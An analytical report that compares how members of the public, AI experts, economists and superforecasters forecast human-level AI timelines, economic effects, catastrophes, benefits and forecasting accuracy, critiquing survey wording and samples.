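A low number on these three questions could therefore come from a sceptic or from someone who expects AI to be everywhere, which makes it riskier to treat the public's lower medians as evidence that it expects weaker AI. Still, the argument about the lawyer's brief takes some thought, and the median layperson spent only about five minutes on each question. There were also more obvious reasons to give a low forecast of work hours. Low forecasters stressed that bartenders and plumbers have little use for a chatbot, and that most organisations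 are slow to change how they work. High forecasters replied that companies such as Microsoft and Google were building AI into software that office workers already used, so nobody would have to decide to adopt it.

The companionship question is easier to interpret, because more use of AI companions would raise the measured share. Respondents who gave high forecasts pointed to widespread loneliness and expected companions to become better at adapting to each user. Those who gave low forecasts thought most people would find such relationships unfulfilling or be ashamed to depend on them. One estimated that about a quarter of adults see a therapist and took that share as the natural limit. The experts' median forecast for 2040 is above that limit, and the public's is below it.

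## When human-level AI will arrive

Members of the public surveyed by LEAP expect slower progress than experts do on most specific measures of AI. But surveys about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at most or all tasks, have usually found that the public expects it sooner than experts do. In 2018, a sample of US adults gave it an even chance of arriving by 2026, while machine-learning researchers had earlier given it an even chance by 2061. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the 35-year gap may not accurately measure how much they disagree.

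### Surveys in which the public expected it sooner

Walsh's *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* makes the fairest comparison, because every group answered the same question at the same time. In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website of news and opinion from universities. Respondents estimated the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

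| Median year for a chance of | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| News readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The news readers gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2060, while the AI experts gave it a 50% chance by about the same year. But these readers were not typical adults. 85% had a degree, and 40% reported an income of at least $100,000. They found the survey at the end of an article about a program that had beaten top poker players and about the automation of jobs. People who have just read such an article and then volunteer for a survey on automation may well expect more from AI than most people do.

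In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research centre then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed a broader sample of 2,000 US adults through YouGov. The chapter of their report titled *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

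Zhang and Dafoe took the experts' forecasts from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Much as FRI does, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year the average passed 50%. That year was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers. The 2026 date is earlier than any date on the public's questionnaire, so it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves. The 54% for 2028 is closer to what people answered.

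The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has asked US adults in its AIMS surveys when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median forecasts from 2023 of two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. *Public opinion on AI safety*, which summarises the 2021 and 2023 surveys, also reports a median of five years until sentient AI and describes the samples as nationally representative.

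These answers are hard to take literally. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing, but the public's median forecasts for the two were three years apart. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans, yet the public expected it no later than AI that matches people. Many respondents probably had no separate view of each term and gave a small number of years for all of them.

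AIMS did not survey experts. The nearest expert figure comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave an even chance of human-level AI arriving by 2047.

| | Public's date | Experts' date | Gap | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | 2039 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | 22 to 26 years | Yes |
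| GovAI, 2018 | 2026 | 2061 | 35 years | No |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years | No |

The public was ahead in all three comparisons. Only Walsh's was a parallel survey, though, and its public sample was the least typical.

### What experts expect now

Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved closer to the public's since 2016. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from round to round, so a change in wording is unlikely to have caused the shift.

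AI Impacts published the latest round of its researcher survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

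The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they don't show what researchers thought of the AI systems of 2026.

LEAP's Wave 8 is more recent, and it set out its definition in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes a different standard, beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

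Panelists estimated the probability that a majority of them will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, and the year they would reach that agreement if they do. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. If the agreement happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

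FRI's post on the results gives no figures for the public on this question, but two other results from the same wave suggest that the public's date would not be early. Laypeople rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 7.25 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.06 for experts. The public's median date for an AI that can do eight-hour software tasks was 2037. A system that met FRI's definition of AGI would have to outperform excellent programmers at nearly all their work, so it could almost certainly do those tasks. A layperson who expects an AI to do them in 2037 should therefore expect AGI no earlier.

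In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median US adult expected superintelligence in about 2028. LEAP's public, surveyed in 2026, didn't expect AI to manage even eight-hour software tasks until about 2037. This gap is more likely to come from differences in the questions or samples than from a change in opinion, because AI improved quickly between the surveys and it would be odd if people had become this much more sceptical.

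### Looser definitions

An easier standard should give an earlier date, and the standards differ a lot.

| | What machines must do | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| GovAI | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation | Well enough to automate it fully |
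| LEAP | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost |

The public in Zhang and Dafoe's survey therefore had an easier standard in mind than the researchers did. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the 35-year gap between the two groups' forecasts, because they thought the gap was too large. They also reported that a pilot survey using the researchers' definition had produced similar results with a different sample of Americans.

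The pilot doesn't support that argument. Zhang and Dafoe ran it in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and respondents gave human-level AI a median chance of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. But the definition published for the pilot describes computer systems that operate with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot shows that a second sample of Americans was also optimistic about an easy standard, but not how they would have answered about a hard one. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Zhang conceded that the researchers' higher bar might have caused some of the difference, though she still considered the gap large.

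The argument from size is also weak, because researchers' own forecasts have differed by more than 35 years depending on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task and others when every occupation will be fully automatable.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
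| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Difference | 105 years | 69 years | 56 years |

Machines should be able to do every occupation at least as soon as they can do every task better and more cheaply than people, because occupations are made up of tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the dates.

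*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when every occupation will be automatable, which depends only on what machines can do, so deployment isn't a good explanation. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the difference is so large. Perhaps people think of "every task" as a list of separate problems to solve, but picture a machine replacing a whole nurse or judge when asked about "every occupation".

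*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools researchers' answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' uncertainty better than the single year 2047 does, and it shows how much a comparison with the public depends on which question the researchers answered.

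Definitions can't explain Walsh's result, however, because all three groups read the same definition. Walsh's AI experts gave 2061, the same year as the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, although Walsh's standard was easier to meet. The standard may still have affected experts' answers, because Walsh asked about professions, and only after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. If thinking about occupations leads researchers to give later dates, that could have cancelled out the effect of the easier standard.

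AI researchers gave early dates in an October 2026 survey that used a loose definition. The news site Cybernews asked 103 of them when a system would be able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore about 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before AI Impacts' 2042. The definition is only one possible cause of the difference, because the sample is small and researchers had seen almost two more years of progress by then.

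### The dates offered as answers

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents for the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years. The published quartiles are mostly 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% and 97%, which suggests that respondents chose from a short list of ranges. Someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive might choose the middle range for the first date and a higher one for each later date, since the chance can only grow with time. A group of such people would give about 50% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068, which is almost exactly what the survey found.

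The results can't show how many people answered this way. A survey could test this by giving half the respondents 10 years as the earliest date and the other half 30. If both halves gave a probability of about 50% for the earliest date they saw, the answers would contain very little information about AI. AI Impacts takes a related precaution when it surveys researchers. It gives some of them years and asks for probabilities, and gives others probabilities and asks for years.

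In Walsh's survey, respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. The public's median of 2039 means that its middle respondent chose 2040, and the AI experts' median of 2061 means that theirs chose 2075. If people chose the first listed date by which they expected a 50% chance, the public's true median could have been as late as 2040 and the experts' as early as 2051. That would still leave a gap of at least 11 years, so the spacing of the listed dates can't explain the whole difference. The experts' dates for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are less reliable because both fall in "after 2100", which has no end date, so they depend on how Walsh treated that option.

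Survey options can be too broad to show when respondents expect an event. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. Walsh reports that none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The median answer was therefore more than 25 years, which could mean any time from 2042 onward.

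Asking for a date doesn't by itself make the public predict earlier dates than experts. LEAP also asks for dates, and its public respondents gave dates years later than experts did for eight-hour software tasks and ForecastBench. Their dates were slightly earlier only for $10 billion companies with very few employees. These questions were about measurable outcomes, unlike those in the older surveys. Respondents with no view of the subject have little basis for an answer in either case, but LEAP's background text at least shows them how far AI has to go.

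### Dates that assume it will happen

The experts' date of 2050 in LEAP assumes that the panel will eventually agree that AGI has arrived. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this would not happen before 2100, and including that chance makes the date later. The probability of agreement becomes 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). If it rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

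Comparing LEAP's 2050 with a public forecast that allowed for "never" would make experts look about seven years more optimistic than they are. This would make the apparent reversal look smaller, because it brings the experts' date closer to the public's. Walsh's medians didn't have this problem because "never" was one of the options, and Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could give a low probability for all three years.

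A survey that asks how many years something will take, as AIMS did, has to decide how to count people who think it will never happen. If they make up a quarter of the sample, including them would move the median to the date that two thirds of those who named a date fall below. Leaving them out could therefore make the public's forecast look several years too early, or more if the answers are widely spread.

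AI Impacts' dates depend on a different assumption, that science continues without disruption, so the researchers it surveyed were supposed to ignore the possibility that a war or a ban would delay AI. LEAP's experts were not told to assume this for the 80%, which may help explain why their date is later than the AI Impacts researchers' 2042.

LEAP's date is later even though its definition is easier in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. The vote may have added some delay, because an expert who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks colleagues will take five years to agree would answer 2050. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences. Expert surveys can therefore differ by eight years in the opposite direction from what their definitions suggest, so a similar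 gap between the public in one survey and experts in another is weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

### Who counts as the public, and as an expert

Walsh's readers were educated and interested in AI, but Zhang and Dafoe's respondents came from a commercial polling panel, and the AIMS samples were designed to represent US adults. All three groups expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did, so an unusual interest in AI can't fully explain the difference.

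Unlike the other public groups, LEAP's had taken part in demanding forecasting studies. If that experience makes people more cautious, it could explain why LEAP's public expected slower progress than experts did, while the other groups expected faster progress. Forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain this caution, since LEAP's more and less accurate laypeople expected similar progress. But even the less accurate ones had more forecasting practice than people in an ordinary poll.

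Technical education made only a modest difference in Zhang and Dafoe's sample. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, compared with 54% among everyone else. The gap was wider for 2068, at 73% against 88%. These graduates saw the same definition and dates as the rest of the public, and their 2028 forecast was much closer to the public's than to that of machine-learning researchers. Either working in the field leads to more cautious forecasts, or much of the difference between the public and the researchers came from differences in the questions they were asked.

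The gap can also disappear with a different choice of experts. Walsh took the definition and the three probabilities from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose survey in 2012 and 2013 had 170 respondents. By Walsh's account, their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2039 for Walsh's news readers and 2061 for Walsh's AI experts. The largest group among the 170 was 72 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The conference-goers were more likely to respond (64% did, against 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

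Laypeople may also really expect human-level AI early and progress on specific tests late. It is hard to see how AI could match people at almost everything by 2028 and still fail at many day-long programming tasks until 2037. Someone could more easily expect the opposite, rapid progress on tests and a long wait for human-level AI, if they believed that test scores reveal little about real work.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, among people who follow AI closely, those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath. If FRI published its public panelists' answers on AGI alongside their dates for the eight-hour tasks, anyone could check whether the same is true of laypeople.

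## Forecasts of growth, jobs, catastrophe and benefits

People who agree about when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about what it would do to jobs, wealth or safety. Laypeople are more pessimistic than experts if they forecast more job losses or deaths, but if they forecast both smaller harms and smaller benefits, they just expect AI to change less.

### A survey of economists, AI professionals and the public

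*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, compares forecasts by 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 US adults. The researchers, several of them from FRI, ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

Experts were even harder to recruit than for LEAP. Only 3% of the 4,866 invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent but did not weight the other groups' answers. The public sample came from CloudResearch Connect, the opt-in panel that LEAP also uses, but because it was unweighted,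 it represents the country less well than LEAP's. Members of the public earned $30 or $40 for the whole survey, while experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents forecast each outcome unconditionally, allowing for everything they thought might happen. They also gave conditional forecasts, which assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The three scenarios resemble those in LEAP's first wave, and the rapid one again includes robots that can help in any home. The researchers reminded respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use.

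On average, the public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%, economists 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%. The public's average was slightly higher here and also higher on LEAP's version of the question, but both differences are equally doubtful because respondents had to forecast a panel's verdict each time.

### Growth, jobs and wealth

The first number in each cell is the group's median unconditional forecast, and the second is its median forecast assuming rapid AI progress. Growth is the yearly average over the five years up to the date. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

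| | Recent value | Economists | AI professionals | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.6% |
| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3% / 55.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |
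| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% / 75.0% | 72.9% / 75.0% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 72.0% / 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | | 75.0% / 80.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% | 74.5% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

All four groups expected growth to stay near its recent rate until 2030, even though the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. Economists explained that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips or power could offset AI's gains. Their 2.5% forecast was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with. Respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently, and the public's forecast of 2.4% exactly matches the recent rate.

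The public forecast higher economic growth for 2050 than economists did, especially if AI progress is rapid. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

The public also expected workforce participation to fall less by 2050 than economists did, by 2.6 percentage points rather than 4.3. Ageing will cause some of any fall, so the researchers estimated AI's part by comparing the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. Economists expected participation in 2050 to be 55.0% after rapid progress and 59.2% after slow progress. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million workers, which the researchers round to 10 million.

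The gap between a group's forecast assuming rapid AI progress and its unconditional forecast is a simpler measure of the same kind. For 2050, the gap is 2.3 percentage points for the public (about 6 million workers), 3.3 for economists (about 9 million), 3.6 for superforecasters and 6.0 for AI professionals (about 16 million). When the researchers pooled the economists' ranges, they also found a serious risk that the medians don't show, with about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 after rapid progress.

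The public was clearly more pessimistic than economists and AI professionals about care and service jobs, which make up 46% of the US labour force. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, economists expected this share to rise to 57.1% by 2050 and AI professionals expected 49.8%, while the public expected it to fall to 42.0%. Economists thought jobs requiring a person to be physically present would be hard to automate. Laypeople may have taken the scenario's household robots more literally and pictured them looking after the elderly.

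The labour force participation rate doesn't capture every job loss, because someone who is laid off and looks for new work is still in the labour force. Economists expected unemployment in 2050 to be 5% overall and 6% if AI progressed rapidly, while AI professionals expected 8% in the rapid case. The paper's main text doesn't give the public's forecast for unemployment.

The public's median forecasts of inequality in 2050 were the same as the economists'. The richest tenth of US households last held 80% of the country's wealth in the late 1930s. Economists still expected median household income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or to $100,000 if progress is rapid.

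Despite these fairly similar forecasts, the public and economists had very different views on policy. Among the public, 57.1% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists, even though economists expected it to raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey.

### Separating the speed of AI progress from its effects

If two people forecast different growth rates, their conditional forecasts can help show whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it would then affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030.

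| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2%, or 4.4%, which is 1.6 points higher than B's. If B raised the chance of rapid progress to 40% and changed nothing else, B's overall forecast would be 3.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If B instead kept the 10% and adopted A's growth figures, B's forecast would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen. A and B therefore disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress, which would not be clear from their overall forecasts alone.

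The public and the economists seem to disagree more about the effects of rapid AI progress than about its likelihood. For 2050, the public's unconditional growth forecast was 2.8% and the economists' was 2.5%. The public gave rapid progress an 18.1% chance and forecast 4.5% growth in that case, which implies growth of about 2.4% otherwise. Substituting the economists' 14.0% chance would lower the public's overall forecast only to 2.7%, while substituting their 3.5% growth forecast for rapid progress would lower it to 2.6%. This check is rough because it combines average probabilities with median growth rates, but in the researchers' analysis of variance, economists also disagreed with one another mainly about effects.

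The method assumes that everyone pictures the same scenario. Each scenario covers progress in both mental tasks and robotics, so an economist who expects excellent software but clumsy robots may forecast less growth under "rapid" progress than one who expects both to be excellent. The method would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think this happened only to a small extent. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

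Conditional questions also make it easier to give inconsistent answers, such as forecasting 3% growth overall but no more than 2.8% in any scenario. The researchers asked people to revise inconsistent answers and removed some of those that remained inconsistent. This is probably one reason why the public's growth medians come from only 261 of its 401 members and its participation medians from 226, compared with 64 and 60 of the 69 economists. The public's results may therefore describe the laypeople who were best at this kind of question.

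### Comparing the results with LEAP's

In February 2026, FRI also asked LEAP's panel about the economy, and an appendix to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares their answers with those from the paper's own survey. LEAP's respondents thought rapid progress was more likely than the paper's respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts differed little. This is some evidence that the economic results would be similar in another sample. But the two surveys aren't independent, because FRI was involved in both and recruited both public samples from the same opt-in panel.

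Two questions about the use of AI produced less agreement between the surveys.

| Median forecast for 2030 | LEAP experts | LEAP public | Economists in the working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 18% | 10% | 10.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity | 7% | Similar to experts | 4.0% |

If these economists had been LEAP's experts, the gap between experts and the public on work hours would have disappeared. The starting value cannot easily explain their lower forecast. The working paper's figure for current use was 3.35%, compared with LEAP's 2%, and a higher starting value should raise forecasts if it has any effect. Economists in general are not obviously more cautious either, since LEAP's own economists answered much as its other experts did. The difference could come from who chose to take part, since 3% of invited experts completed the working paper's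 survey.

LEAP had already asked about employment in Wave 1, but the answers are a poor check on the participation forecasts. The question covered particular types of work, such as blue-collar jobs, and the number of jobs can rise while participation falls if the population grows. FRI also printed an incorrect blue-collar total, which makes the answers even harder to interpret.

### Catastrophes and smaller harms

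In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP's panel made forecasts about several harms that AI might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
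|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 2030 figures deserve less weight because FRI's experiment on extinction risk showed that the format of a question can change such small probabilities enormously.

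If progress is rapid, the experts' median forecasts were a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. These medians are consistent, since the second category includes the first and must be at least as likely. A few experts could still have given the first a higher probability than the second without changing the order of the medians. The post's text gives no catastrophe medians for superforecasters or the public, so this check covers only experts.

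FRI also calculated what share of each expert's total catastrophic risk came from AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. In the slow case, an AI risk of 2% and a share of 30% imply a total risk of about 7%, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. The rapid case also leaves about 5 points (15% minus 10%). The typical expert seems to expect rapid progress to raise the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. These calculations are only approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

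Experts gave a median probability of 62% to a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

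Experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that such a disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Their overall probabilities for 2035 are therefore about 31% and 35%, respectively. The public thought the disaster about as likely by 2050 as superforecasters thought it by 2035.

Superforecasters gave the highest probability here, although in the XPT they had thought human extinction much less likely than experts did. These positions are compatible, because someone can expect AI to cause a deadly accident and still doubt that any accident would grow into a threat to humanity. In Wave 9, some forecasters argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before a catastrophe could happen.

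The post's text gives no public figures for the other three harms and policy responses in the wave:

- **Restrictions on AI releases.** The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.
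- **Authoritarian government.** Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian in the index that FRI used. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten would do so by 2040.
- **Cybercrime.** People reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

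The cybercrime forecasts show why a difference between scenarios isn't necessarily an effect of AI. Experts expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one, although nearly half of 2026 had passed and later AI progress cannot change that year's losses. Respondents may have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress already had more capable AI in 2026. Such a world might also differ from a slow-progress one in ways unrelated to AI.

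Experts' forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progress is rapid. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts gave a one in four chance that losses would be $93 billion or more if AI progress is rapid.

### Health, wealth and happiness

The panel forecast the benefits of AI in Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median forecasts in the most detail.

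| | Recent value | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 | Smaller difference between scenarios |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years | Not in the post's text |
| GDP growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | Not in the post's text | 5% | Not in the post's text |

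Many forecasters doubted that new treatments from AI would do much to reduce deaths from these diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from patients. Several thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

If AI progress is rapid, experts expected US life expectancy to rise by 16 years in the 77 years after 2023, only slightly more than the rise of about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. If progress is slow, they expected a rise of six years, less than half the earlier gain.

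The 5% growth forecast is well above the 3.5% that the economists in the working paper gave for the US in 2050 after rapid progress, and close to the AI professionals' 5.3%. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because LEAP's experts include both economists and AI professionals, and the Wave 10 question covered all advanced economies. For emerging and developing economies, experts expected growth of about 6% in 2050 with rapid progress, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poorer ones would lose the industry through which such countries have usually developed.

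The panel also forecast how much money US chatbot users would need, on average, to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters predicted that this would be about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users who would demand very large sums raise this average, so the typical user probably values AI at much less. The post's text doesn't give the general public's forecast for this either.

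Forecasters didn't expect these changes to make people much happier. On a scale from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives at an average of 5.44 in 2025. Most of the groups' medians for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none was above 6.1 in any scenario. Respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average. The public and experts in the working paper also expected Americans' life satisfaction to stay close to its present level, however fast AI improved.

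Among the benefits in Wave 10, the public most clearly expected less change than experts in deaths from disease. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups expected fewer deaths after rapid progress than after slow progress, but the public expected a smaller difference. The public had also put the probability of an AI-driven disaster at little more than half the experts' figure. Laypeople seem to expect fewer lives saved and fewer disasters because they doubt how powerful AI will be, not because they have more confidence in its safety.

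## Which group has been more accurate

The public expects AI to change less than experts expect it to, and few outcomes are known so far that could show whether the public is right. Experts and superforecasters have clearly been more accurate than the public, but on questions that were mostly about subjects other than AI. Nearly every group has underestimated AI progress, so the groups that forecast more progress have usually been closer.

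### Brier scores and skill scores

A group's Brier score is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, so lower is better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecaster, because anyone who answers 50% every time will get it.

A skill score compares one group's Brier score with another's. With the public as the reference, it is:

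skill = 1 − (experts' Brier score ÷ public's Brier score)

A skill of 1 means that the experts' forecasts were perfect, 0 means that they were as accurate as the public's, and a negative number means that they were less accurate. Suppose both groups forecast three events, and only the first happens.

| | Experts' forecast | Public's forecast | Experts' penalty | Public's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
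| Event A (happens) | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Event B (doesn't happen) | 30% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Event C (doesn't happen) | 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.047 | 0.120 |

The experts' skill is 1 − 0.047/0.120, or 61%. If event C had happened, the penalty for it would have been 0.81 for the experts and 0.64 for the public. Their average penalties would then have been 0.313 and 0.320, and the experts' skill only 2%. A single surprise can erase almost all of a group's lead, so a skill score from a handful of questions is weak evidence of which group is more accurate.

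A skill score also depends on which forecasts are used for comparison. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, disputed a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were near chance. The claim was based on a Brier score of 0.207, which is a skill of 17% compared with answering 50% every time. The same forecasts would have negative skill compared with a group that scored 0.15.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

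The broadest check comes from the XPT, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 report by FRI, analysed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

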